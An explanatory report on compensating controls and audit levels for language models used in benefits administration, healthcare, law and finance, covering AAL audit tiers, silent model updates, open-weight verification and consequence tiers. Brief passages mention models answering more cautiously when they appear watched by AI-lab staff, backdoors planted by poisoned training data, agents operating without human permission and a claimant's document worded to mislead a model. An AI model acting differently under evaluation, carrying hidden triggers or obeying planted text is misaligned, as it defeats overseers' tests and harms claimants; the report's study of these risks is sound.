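# Compensating controls for language models in health, law, finance and public services

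## What a compensating control is, and why language models need them

A compensating control is a measure that an organisation uses in place of a check or safeguard it cannot carry out, and it is meant to reduce the risk by as much as the missing one would have. Computer-security specialists and financial auditors have used the idea for years. It also fits a problem that hospitals, law firms, banks and public offices now have with language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text and write new text on request. Another company usually built the model and keeps much about it private, so the institution cannot examine it as closely as the risks require.

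Suppose an office that decides unemployment benefit claims wants a language model to draft its decision letters from the case file. Each letter tells a claimant whether the office will pay, why, and by what date the claimant must appeal. The office would rent the model over the internet from the company that built it. The manager wants to know whether the model learned the current benefit rules or the ones the legislature replaced two years ago, but the company does not disclose what text it used to train the model. The manager also wants the model that passed the office's tests in March to still be writing the letters in June, but the contract lets the company change it at any time. A draft with the wrong appeal date reads as smoothly as a correct one, and a claimant who trusts it may lose the right to appeal.

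Real agencies are close to this position. The tool that Michigan uses to read food-assistance cases runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building and running AI applications, according to the Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that an earlier Michigan model, deployed in 2013 to find unemployment fraud, led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

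Here, a control is any measure that prevents an error or catches it before it does harm. The primary control is the one that a rule, a professional standard or prudence requires first. For the benefits office, that means inspecting the model's training data and keeping the model fixed at a tested version. If the office can do neither, it might have an adjudicator (the official who decides claims) check every draft against the case file before the letter goes out. This check would be a compensating control if it caught enough errors to make up for the missing primary controls.

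### Where the idea comes from

The payment card industry sets the most exact conditions for compensating controls. Appendix B of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) allows one only where a "legitimate and documented" technical or business constraint prevents a company from meeting a requirement as written. The control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, go beyond what the standard already requires for the same item, and address any extra risk from not meeting the original requirement.

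One of the appendix's examples resembles the benefits office's situation. A vendor has not yet released a security update, so the business separates off part of its network, lets only the necessary devices reach the weak point, and monitors all traffic going there. None of this needs the vendor's help. In another example, a business that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot count its rules on password complexity and lockouts as a compensating control, because those rules don't stop an eavesdropper from reading the passwords and the standard already requires them.

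US federal agencies follow a somewhat looser standard. *SP 800-53B*, a catalogue of baseline security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for "equivalent or comparable protection" and a written reason why the agency could not use the baseline control. For example, a small organisation that cannot split a sensitive task between two employees may audit the work more often or screen its staff more strictly.

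The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, also requires compensating controls to be precise. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's financial controls, a compensating control mitigates a weakness only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. A finance director who only skims quarterly totals might notice a missing hundred million but overlook a missing five million. If five million is material, this check is not precise enough to count. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) offers limits on use or closer monitoring as controls when a bank must use a model before validating it, although the guidance does not cover generative AI.

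### The tests of a real compensating control

These rules imply five tests for a compensating control: it serves the same purpose as the missing check, reduces the risk as much, is recorded in writing, has itself been tested, and ends when the reason for it does.

A compensating control can easily serve only part of the purpose of the control it replaces. Inspecting the training data could show that a model is likely to misstate the law and to treat some groups of claimants worse than others. An adjudicator who compares each draft letter with the file can catch a misstated rule, but will probably miss a slightly harsher tone towards one group, because each letter looks acceptable alone and the pattern appears only across hundreds. The office would need a further measure to detect that pattern, such as a monthly comparison of letters by type of claimant. If the law already requires an official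 to approve every decision letter, the card industry's reasoning implies that this approval does not count as a compensating control on its own, so the office has to add something to it.

It is hardest to show that the measure reduces the risk *as far* as the control it replaces. A business with an unpatched device knows what the flaw is, but the benefits office does not know what an inspection of the model would have found, so it cannot say how much risk the inspection would have removed. Instead, it has to estimate how often drafts contain serious errors and what share of those errors the adjudicators catch. Without some measurement of both, the office has little basis for calling its review a compensating control. A first year without incident is also poor evidence. Auditors under the PCAOB standard judge a weakness by whether it could reasonably let a misstatement through, even if none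 has occurred.

The written record can be short. The card standard's worksheet covers the constraint, control, objective, added risk, validation and maintenance. The constraint entry deserves the most suspicion. *All About INFI*, a set of training slides by O'Connor and Bloomfield from the card industry's standards body, rules out business convenience and poor planning as reasons. By that measure, an office that never asked its supplier for notice of updates has a weak case for saying it could not get any.

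The PCAOB ranks the evidence from testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. A colleague's fresh review of a sample of an adjudicator's approved letters is therefore much stronger evidence than her assurance that she reads every draft. The colleague should not be the person who designed the review. The card industry has the same rule for its assessors, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* restated it in June 2026.

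The last test concerns time. NIST notes that some compensating controls are needed only until the organisation updates its system, and card assessors re-examine each one every year. If the benefits office moved to a model on its own machines, it could drop its daily checks for unannounced changes. With rented models the constraint may well last for years, which makes the yearly re-examination more important, since people can end up signing off without checking in a review that everyone expected to be temporary. A compensating control also doesn't cover work done before it was introduced, so an office that sent unchecked letters for six months and then began reviewing them would still have to reopen the old cases.

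### Accepting the risk, insuring against it, and adding a disclaimer

Institutions have other responses to a risk they cannot check, and it is easy to list these as controls.

Accepting the risk means deciding to tolerate it. If the office's director signs a memo approving the release of drafts without review because errors are rare enough, the memo records who made the decision, but the claimant is as likely to receive a wrong letter as before. Some acceptance is unavoidable because every control leaves residual risk, the expected harm that remains once the controls are in place. NIST therefore makes acceptance a separate step, in which the organisation assesses and accepts the risks that come with the compensating control.

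Insurance pays for harm after it happens. Suppose a law firm files a brief with a court decision that a model made up, and the client loses the case. The firm's liability policy may pay the client, but it did nothing to keep the invented decision out of the brief. If an insurer issues the policy only on the condition that a lawyer checks every citation, the check is the control, and the insurer's requirement is the reason the firm has it.

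A disclaimer leaves the reader to do the checking. The benefits office could print on each letter that a computer drafted it and that it may contain mistakes. The claimant would then have to find any mistakes, usually without the case file or training in benefit law. It is more useful to print a telephone number that claimants can call to have an official re-examine the decision, but the protection then comes from the official's review, and only claimants who call receive it.

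### The parties

Four parties are usually involved. The provider builds and supplies the model. The deploying institution uses it and is accountable for the result. A supervising professional, such as an adjudicator, a doctor or a lawyer, reviews the model's output. The affected person bears the consequences, and usually has no contract with the provider and no say in the choice of model.

Most of these roles appear in the trial that Magesh and colleagues ran with Colorado's labour department. Their system suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and they tested it on historical unemployment claims. The department was the deploying institution, and its adjudicators could edit the suggested questions, delete them or write their own. Claimants were affected persons, and so in a way were their former employers, who can contest a claim and appeal the decision.

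The provider's role was divided there. The researchers adapted an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to download, and ran it inside the department's own secure computing environment because the claims data could not leave it. The role is often divided in rented services too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default and OpenAI's own service does not, so the same OpenAI model behaves differently depending on which company serves it. An institution may therefore need answers from two or three companies and find that none of them can describe the whole system.

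### Which primary checks are out of reach

A model's training data affects what it is likely to get wrong. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the indicators changed and some became stricter. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score on, say, a law examination reflects skill or memorised answers. IBM scored 95 on the index, which suggests that the secrecy an institution faces depends partly on its choice of supplier.

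A model's internal workings are no easier to see. The summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Disclosure would only partly help. A benefits office with the complete model on its own server would still struggle to work out from billions of numbers why one letter cited the wrong rule.

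Version stability is the check buyers are most likely to assume they have. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers' public documents and services in 2026. All nine label their models with dates or version numbers, but only five document a way to pin a version, which means to keep using one fixed release. The Chinese company DeepSeek served a succession of models under the name "deepseek-chat", with ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even when a version is pinned, the provider can change the standing instructions, the safety filters or the routing of requests around the model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one the provider evaluated. Such verification seems technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a fingerprint computed from its contents.

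Such changes do happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months and tracked shifts in the probabilities that the models assigned to possible next words. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be stable. An institution can keep an open-weight model from changing only by running its own copy, as Colorado's labour department did, but doing so reveals nothing more about the data the model was trained on.

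An institution can partly compensate for this last gap. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that it write down which failures it will not tolerate, test for each kind separately so that a better average cannot hide a worse result on something critical, and hold back any update that fails. The benefits office could keep fifty old cases with known correct letters, run them every morning, and stop using the drafts if one appeal date came out wrong. The evidence for the method is thin so far. The researchers tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, and one piece of code passed every test one day but failed one the next. That may point to a silent change, but identical prompts also passed and failed from run to run, so chance could explain it. The office can hold back an update only if the old version remains available. Otherwise it can only find out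 that something has already changed, perhaps after a morning's letters have gone out.

### Three families of measures

A deploying institution can take three kinds of measures. Human supervision gives a person the power to change or stop the model's work before it causes harm. Limits on use restrict the tasks, users, data, actions or volume for which the institution may use the model. Declining deployment means not using a model for a given purpose, which removes both the risk and any benefit, and it remains available when neither of the other measures can pass the tests above. The choice depends on how bad an error would be and on the model's audit level, which is how deeply anyone other than the provider has checked it. One institution can use all three measures at once. The benefits office, for example, might let the model draft award letters with an adjudicator approving each one, have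 staff write the refusal letters, and not use the model to decide who gets paid.

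## How far a model has been audited

A model's audit level is how deeply someone other than its provider has checked it. The checker may be a specialist evaluator, a regulator, a university group or the deploying institution. The benefits office needs to know the level before it chooses its controls.

Suppose a supplier tells the office that independent experts have audited its letter-drafting tool. That could be true of even a very limited audit, so the office would need to ask what the supplier let the experts see (access), how much of it they examined (depth), and whether they examined the underlying model, the finished tool or an office's use of the tool (object).

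Good access does not guarantee a thorough audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents help an auditor no more than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Someone with only a login may learn more by running two thousand old claims through the tool and comparing each letter it produces with the one the office sent.

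An audit can also report no problems because the auditors lacked the access to find them. The rating system in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves its lowest grade for systems that evaluators did not have enough access to judge. The next grade up is for systems that they could judge and that fell short of baseline industry expectations. If the evaluators cannot see even one stage of a system's life, the whole system gets the lowest grade.

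*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate audits of the provider's governance, of the model before release, and of the applications that others build on it. The paper called for all three because a language model's risks are hard to assess apart from the setting in which people use it. Even an audit of the application may cover a tool as the supplier sells it, rather than as a particular benefits office has set it up.

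### What each kind of access can reveal

An institution with the least access has only the provider's own statements. From these it can learn which tests the provider ran and which weaknesses the provider admits, but not whether the tests were good or what the provider left out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, but METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much. A careful reader of the public report might have noticed these weaknesses.

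The next report, the August edition, was harder to judge from outside. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the report and much other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

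Testing through an interface requires only permission to send requests and read the answers. A benefits office, for example, could measure how often the model's drafts misstate an appeal date. It could also change the claimant's name while keeping the facts the same, to see whether the tone shifts. The office could not learn from these tests why an error happened, what text the model was trained on, or how the model behaves on requests that nobody thought to try.

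A small test can miss rare errors. If the office runs its fifty old cases and every letter comes out right, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, because a model with that error rate would get all fifty right about one time in twenty. If 300 cases all come out right, the same reasoning lowers the upper limit to about 1%, which could still mean 500 wrong letters a year for an office that sends 50,000.

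There is also some evidence that models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be setting them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. So a tester should make the requests look like the office's ordinary work.

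With partial internal access, outsiders can interview staff or see some of what the provider keeps from the public, such as training logs, incident records, the model's unedited reasoning, or a version without its safety filters. They may find gaps between what the provider says and what it does, but they learn little about whatever it chose not to show them, and the public may get only their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as the reason that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know that evidence is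 missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Anyone with the full weights can run a private copy, hold it fixed, test it as often as they like, study its internal activity and remove its safety training to see how it behaves without it. But they cannot read the training data off the weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's weights do not by default link back to the text that shaped them. An office with the weights could establish that the model cites the repealed benefit rules, but not whether the new rules were missing from the training data or just outnumbered by the old ones.

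That question can be answered when the provider also publishes the training data and the recipe, meaning the code and settings used to turn the data into the model. The office, or more likely a university group, could then search the data for both sets of rules and for the questions from any exam on which the model scored well. Even with this access, they could not be sure that the next letter will be right, because a model can get a rule wrong even when its training data states it correctly.

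### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes the most detailed scale for audits of AI companies. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and applies to developers whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art. A higher level gives readers more reason to believe the audit's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
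|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Interface access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; incident and decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; checking that the deployed model is the audited one | Early to mid-2026 |
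| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety communications; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; weights and data; sites and staff at short notice | Verification of the hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

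The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most at present. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and could conclude only something like "in three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They can catch sloppy safety work or a company that reported only its favourable results. They would probably miss a long-running effort to conceal something, or a fault in a system outside their sample.

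Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To them, AAL-3 seems very difficult and AAL-4 impossible for now, and the 2027 dates depend on large investments beginning soon. AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate cheating by a well-funded company, so its methods resemble arms-control inspection. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, which is too expensive for a benefits office to commission.

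### Second-level audits so far

By that timetable, AAL-2 audits should have been possible by mid-2026. As of early December, no published audit appears to carry the label, but METR's work has come fairly close.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with the models' unedited reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. METR used this access to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window lasted one month. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public being told. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

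The later work at Anthropic went deeper into one company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work resembled an AAL-2 audit in duration and access, but it addressed only the pace of AI research. An AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's security, governance and safety processes, a scope that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes as the most expansive in the existing audit literature. The same paper says that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. A supplier could therefore cite an evaluation that met AEF-1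 but was much shallower than an AAL-2 audit.

METR is also careful with the word "audit", and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. A buyer who hears that METR "audited" a model should ask for the report and check what it covers.

A fuller audit may come soon. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, and it also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Critics doubt that people who share an office with the staff can stay independent of them. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

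### Why an audited provider does not make a hospital's use safe

Suppose a provider passes an AAL-2 audit and a hospital then uses the provider's model to write discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. The hospital's software passes only the five most recent notes to the model, but a nurse recorded the patient's penicillin allergy in an older one. The model summarises the five notes accurately, but the letter to the family doctor does not mention the allergy.

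No audit of the provider would have found this fault, because it is in the hospital's software. The AALs grade confidence in conclusions about whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and follows its own safety rules. False medical information is among the risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider. But auditors who examine how a company handles that risk in general have not seen this hospital's records, its instructions to the model, or the doctors who will sign the letters.

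A system can also fail when each of its parts works properly. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second AI service classifies the combination as a crisis, and a language model writes a suitable response to a crisis. The result is a formal report about a passing moment of stress. Auditors who tested the three parts separately might have passed them all. The point applies to most products that institutions buy, because several companies control different parts and each sees mainly its own.

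A provider's audit is still useful to the hospital. If AAL-2 auditors have confirmed that the model on sale is the one they examined, that settles one of the questions about version stability that a customer cannot answer alone. Evidence that the provider reports its test results honestly also gives the hospital more reason to believe the provider's other documentation. But to find out about the allergy, someone has to run the complete product on the hospital's own records, including awkward ones, and compare the summaries with the charts.

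### Are open models better audited?

How much of an open model outsiders can inspect depends on which parts are published, although people often assume that any open model has been checked more thoroughly. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between open weights, open data and an open pipeline (the recipe). Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 have open weights only. A smaller group, including Apertus and the research institute Ai2's OLMo, publishes all three.

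The record of one leading evaluator, METR, suggests that the deepest checks have gone to closed models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models since 2023. Twelve, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and neither company took part. METR could download those weights, but it had no partner to provide internal documents or answer questions. The list shows that open weights do not guarantee the kind of examination that AAL-2 describes. It does not show that open models get less scrutiny overall, because it covers only one evaluator and academic researchers study open models heavily.

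Zingg and colleagues doubt that even full openness lets users verify a model without trusting its developer. They consider the comparison with open-source software misleading. A programmer can read source code and rebuild the program from it to confirm that the two match, but nobody can read a language model's weights in that way. The training data is too large to inspect closely, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Training the same model twice on the same data also normally gives different weights, so a user cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

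Openness also creates security risks. Attackers can use the published weights to devise better attacks, and developers have no simple, robust way to patch a model once someone finds a weakness. In a benefits office, for example, a claimant might upload a document worded to mislead that particular model. But Zingg and colleagues point out that users of a fully open model can run every test available for a closed one and many more, and that nobody can take the model away from them. They do not recommend a single level of openness for everyone.

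OPEN-1B, released in September 2026 by the company Gensyn, removes one of these objections, at least for a small model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call it the first fully auditable open-source language model. They had to overcome differences in rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits works out (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, because it rounds 1008 up. Real machines keep many more digits, but different processors add long sums in different orders, and over a whole training run the discrepancies lead to different weights. An outsider who repeats the training and gets a different model cannot tell whether the cause was rounding or undisclosed data.

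Gensyn's software fixes the order of every sum on every supported machine, which slows the computation somewhat. It also fixes the order in which the model reads its training text, however many computers share the work. An auditor can then replay any one training step on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches the published record bit for bit. Replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to certify individual steps until every step is covered.

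This is an advance because it can prove that a developer trained a model exactly as it said. But "fully auditable" means only that people can audit all of OPEN-1B's training. How much they have audited depends on how many steps they have replayed. Even a perfect replay would not reveal a backdoor in the training data, since it would only confirm that the poisoned documents went in as published. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of 2025, has more than 400 times as many. Zingg and colleagues judged in October that verifiable training was not yet efficient enough for frontier models. Another approach is to run the training inside sealed hardware that the chip maker vouches for, but this has worked only at small scale so far, and it shifts the trust to the chip maker.

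Open models are easier to audit, and some have had a lot of scrutiny, but an institution cannot assume that anyone has checked the one it wants to use.

### How an audit goes out of date

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors examined it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

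The most obvious reason an audit stops applying is an update to the model, since tests of the old version are weak evidence of how the new one behaves. Changes to settings can matter as much, and the institution often makes them itself. If a manager adds "keep letters under 200 words" to the standing instructions, the model may drop the paragraph on appeal rights. The company that hosts the model may also store its weights at lower precision to save money, or tighten a safety filter in a way that stops the model from discussing a claimant's medical condition.

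New tools usually change the system the most. If the office connects its drafting model to the claims database, the model can draw on the wrong claimant's record, an error that was impossible during the earlier tests. If it can also send letters, a bad draft can go out as a decision. Neumann and Singh add that AI agents may choose their tools while they work, so the system an auditor examined may differ slightly from the one that later handles a case.

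An audit can also go out of date when nothing in the system has changed. If the legislature shortens the appeal period from 30 days to 21, the same model with the same settings starts producing letters with the wrong deadline. The audit could also become outdated if the office starts handling claims from seasonal farm workers and its test cases included no such claims.

Repeating a full audit after every small change would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as a company's governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes quickly. An institution can do something similar on a small scale by recording the model version, instructions, settings, tools, source documents and kinds of case that its tests covered. When one of these changes, it repeats the tests that the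 change could affect. For example, if it starts using the model to write shorter letters, it would check that they still include everything essential. If it switched to a new model, it would repeat all the tests.

### A working scale

Institutions need a measure that is simpler than the AALs and also covers how they use the model. The five levels below are a working scale for this discussion. No regulator or professional body has adopted them as a standard, and their numbers do not correspond to those of the AALs.

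| Audit level | What someone other than the provider has done | What remains largely unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims only | Nothing beyond reading the provider's statements | Whether the statements are true |
| 2. Tested from outside | Tested the model on general tasks | How the finished product handles the institution's own cases |
| 3. Tested in use | Tested the complete product on the institution's own kinds of case, with the settings it will use | Rare errors, the training data and the provider's internal practices |
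| 4. Examined inside | All of level 3, and used internal access to check the provider's main claims | Whatever the provider did not show |
| 5. Traced to training | All of level 4, and checked the weights against the training data and recipe | Well-hidden flaws in the data, and cases unlike any in the tests |

A model's level depends on the checks people have done, so an open-weight model that nobody has tested is at level 1. Each level applies to one use. The benefits office's model might be at level 3 for award letters and at level 2 for spotting fraud, if the office has never tried it on fraud cases. A model that fails half its tests at level 3 has still reached level 3, because the level describes the checking rather than the result, but the office should not use it.

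The levels place tests of the institution's own use below an examination of the provider because a missed allergy or a wrong appeal date is far more likely to turn up in the institution's own cases than in the provider's records. This order is a judgement, and some would reverse it. Under this order, a model with an excellent AAL-2 audit stays at level 2 for a hospital that has not tested it on its own charts.

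Most institutions that rent a model can reach level 3 on their own, but level 4 requires the provider's cooperation. Colorado's labour department, which tested its system on historical claims, would be at level 3. An institution's level can also fall. If the benefits office tests its drafting tool thoroughly in March and the supplier switches to a new model in June, the office drops to level 2, or to level 1 if nobody outside the company has tested the new model yet. It stays there until it has run its cases again.

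## Matching controls to audit level and consequence

Once the manager knows a model's audit level, they can choose its controls using a short formula that combines two views. Each view leaves out something the other includes. One common view is that the less anyone has checked a model, the more closely an institution should supervise it. The rival view is that the job matters more, so a model that writes refusal letters needs close supervision however well auditors know it, while a model that tidies up meeting notes needs little even if nobody has audited it.

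### The argument from audit level

Written out in full, the argument for supervising less audited models more closely has five premises:

1. An institution should choose controls that bring the expected harm down to a level it can defend.
2. Other things being equal, expected harm rises with the rate at which the model makes serious errors.
3. The less anyone has checked a model, the higher the error rate that the institution cannot rule out.
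4. An institution that does not know whether the rate is high or low should plan for the higher one.
5. Stronger controls remove more of the harm.

Controls should reduce harm to a defensible level. Other things being equal, a model that makes more errors will do more harm, but the harm also depends on what the model is used for. For example, a model that drafts invitations to an office party can make many errors without hurting anyone.

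The premise about checking holds for tests on the kinds of case the institution handles, but much less for an audit of the provider's practices. The size of the test also matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how well a run of 520 test prompts without a failure distinguishes a good model from one that fails twice as often. If the worse model fails once in 100 prompts, it is only 7% as likely as the better one to complete the run without a failure, so such a run is strong evidence that the model is the better one. If the worse model fails once in 1,000 prompts, that figure rises to 77%, and the test hardly helps to tell the two apart.

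The premise also applies only to audits that found no serious problems, because a model reaches a higher audit level even if it performs badly in the tests.

If a model adopted to save the office time is bad, claimants could lose their appeals. That is a reason to make the office bear the uncertainty by assuming the higher error rate until it has tested the model. But an office that assumes the worst about every new tool, and never about its own staff, can end up keeping a process that makes more mistakes. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) suggests a less rigid approach for cases of high uncertainty, in which a public body decides in advance which incidents or newly found capabilities will automatically trigger independent review, closer human oversight or suspension.

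The premise that stronger controls remove more harm is the one most likely to fail in practice. If an adjudicator misses wrong dates because the letters read smoothly, a second adjudicator who reads them the same way may miss the same ones. Stronger control may then require limiting the model's use more tightly, or not using it at all, rather than adding more review.

The argument therefore supports only the claim that, when two models do the same job and have equally good test results, the one that has had fewer tests needs stronger controls.

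### The argument from consequence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the rival view in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email that tells someone a project is due and asks them to open an attachment. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so nobody can tell from the model alone whether its emails are safe.

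*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats risk as arising when an organisation gives a system a particular question to answer. It considers how much the system's output influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A model's summary has more influence when a doctor reads nothing else than when the doctor also reads the full chart. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a system's autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single malfunction, for example when a model can send letters as well as draft them.

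This view has practical advantages. The benefits office cannot see the model's training data, but it knows what happens to a claimant who appeals a week late. That knowledge still holds if the supplier changes the model overnight, whereas the office's earlier test results no longer apply. A good audit result can also make people careless. A hospital that hears its model has passed an AAL-2 audit may stop checking for missing allergies, even though the audit never covered them.

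Governments have often based their rules on a system's potential consequences. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate decisions. It assigns each project one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. Of the 169 possible risk points, up to 52 come from the decision's impact on people and 55 from the data the system uses, but only 15 from the algorithm. The EDPS (2026), the European Union's data protection supervisor, asks for human oversight in proportion to the risk to individuals and society. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, also uses tiers based on consequence.

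A consequence tier ranks a use by how bad, how widespread and how reversible the harm from an error would be. An earlier version of the Government of Canada page describes a scale from decisions with reversible, brief effects to those with irreversible, perpetual effects. The four tiers below adapt that idea. Like the audit levels, they are a working scale with no official standing.

| Consequence tier | What an error can do | Example |
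|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Waste time, until someone corrects it the same day | A wrong name in meeting notes |
| 2. Moderate | Cost someone money or delay that the institution can fully put right | An award letter with the wrong payment date |
| 3. Serious | Cost someone health, liberty, money or a legal right, with a correction that may come too late | A refusal letter with the wrong appeal date |
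| 4. Severe | Cause permanent harm, or serious harm to many people at once | A fatal drug dose; false fraud findings against thousands of claimants |

An institution should set the tier before it adds any controls. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one just by requiring a human to be involved, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Safeguards do not change a project's impact level under the Canadian rules either. If the office moved refusal letters down to tier 2 because an adjudicator reads them, and then relied on the same adjudicator as its control, it would count her work twice. A lower tier could be justified if the office changed the model's task, for example by having it only sort incoming forms by date.

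Narayanan and Kapoor's rival view is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to accidents. They set aside the harm that results when people rely too much on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and accepted that it makes sense to study models to understand that harm. Hospitals, law firms and benefits offices face this kind of harm. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more moderately that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

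An office also cannot judge from consequence alone whether its controls are sufficient. Suppose one model gets the appeal date wrong in one refusal letter out of fifty, and another in one out of five thousand. Both models fall in the same tier, but the same review would let through a hundred times as many bad letters from the first. The Canadian tool also shows how a scheme of this kind can reward ignorance. Departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, so on the risk questions, a department that knows little about its algorithm could score lower than one that investigated and found a problem.

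People who set controls by consequence tend to require auditing too. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review of every project above the lowest impact level, and more experts as the level rises. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends more evidence and more oversight for riskier deployments. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing, with particularly strong ones for fields such as health and defence.

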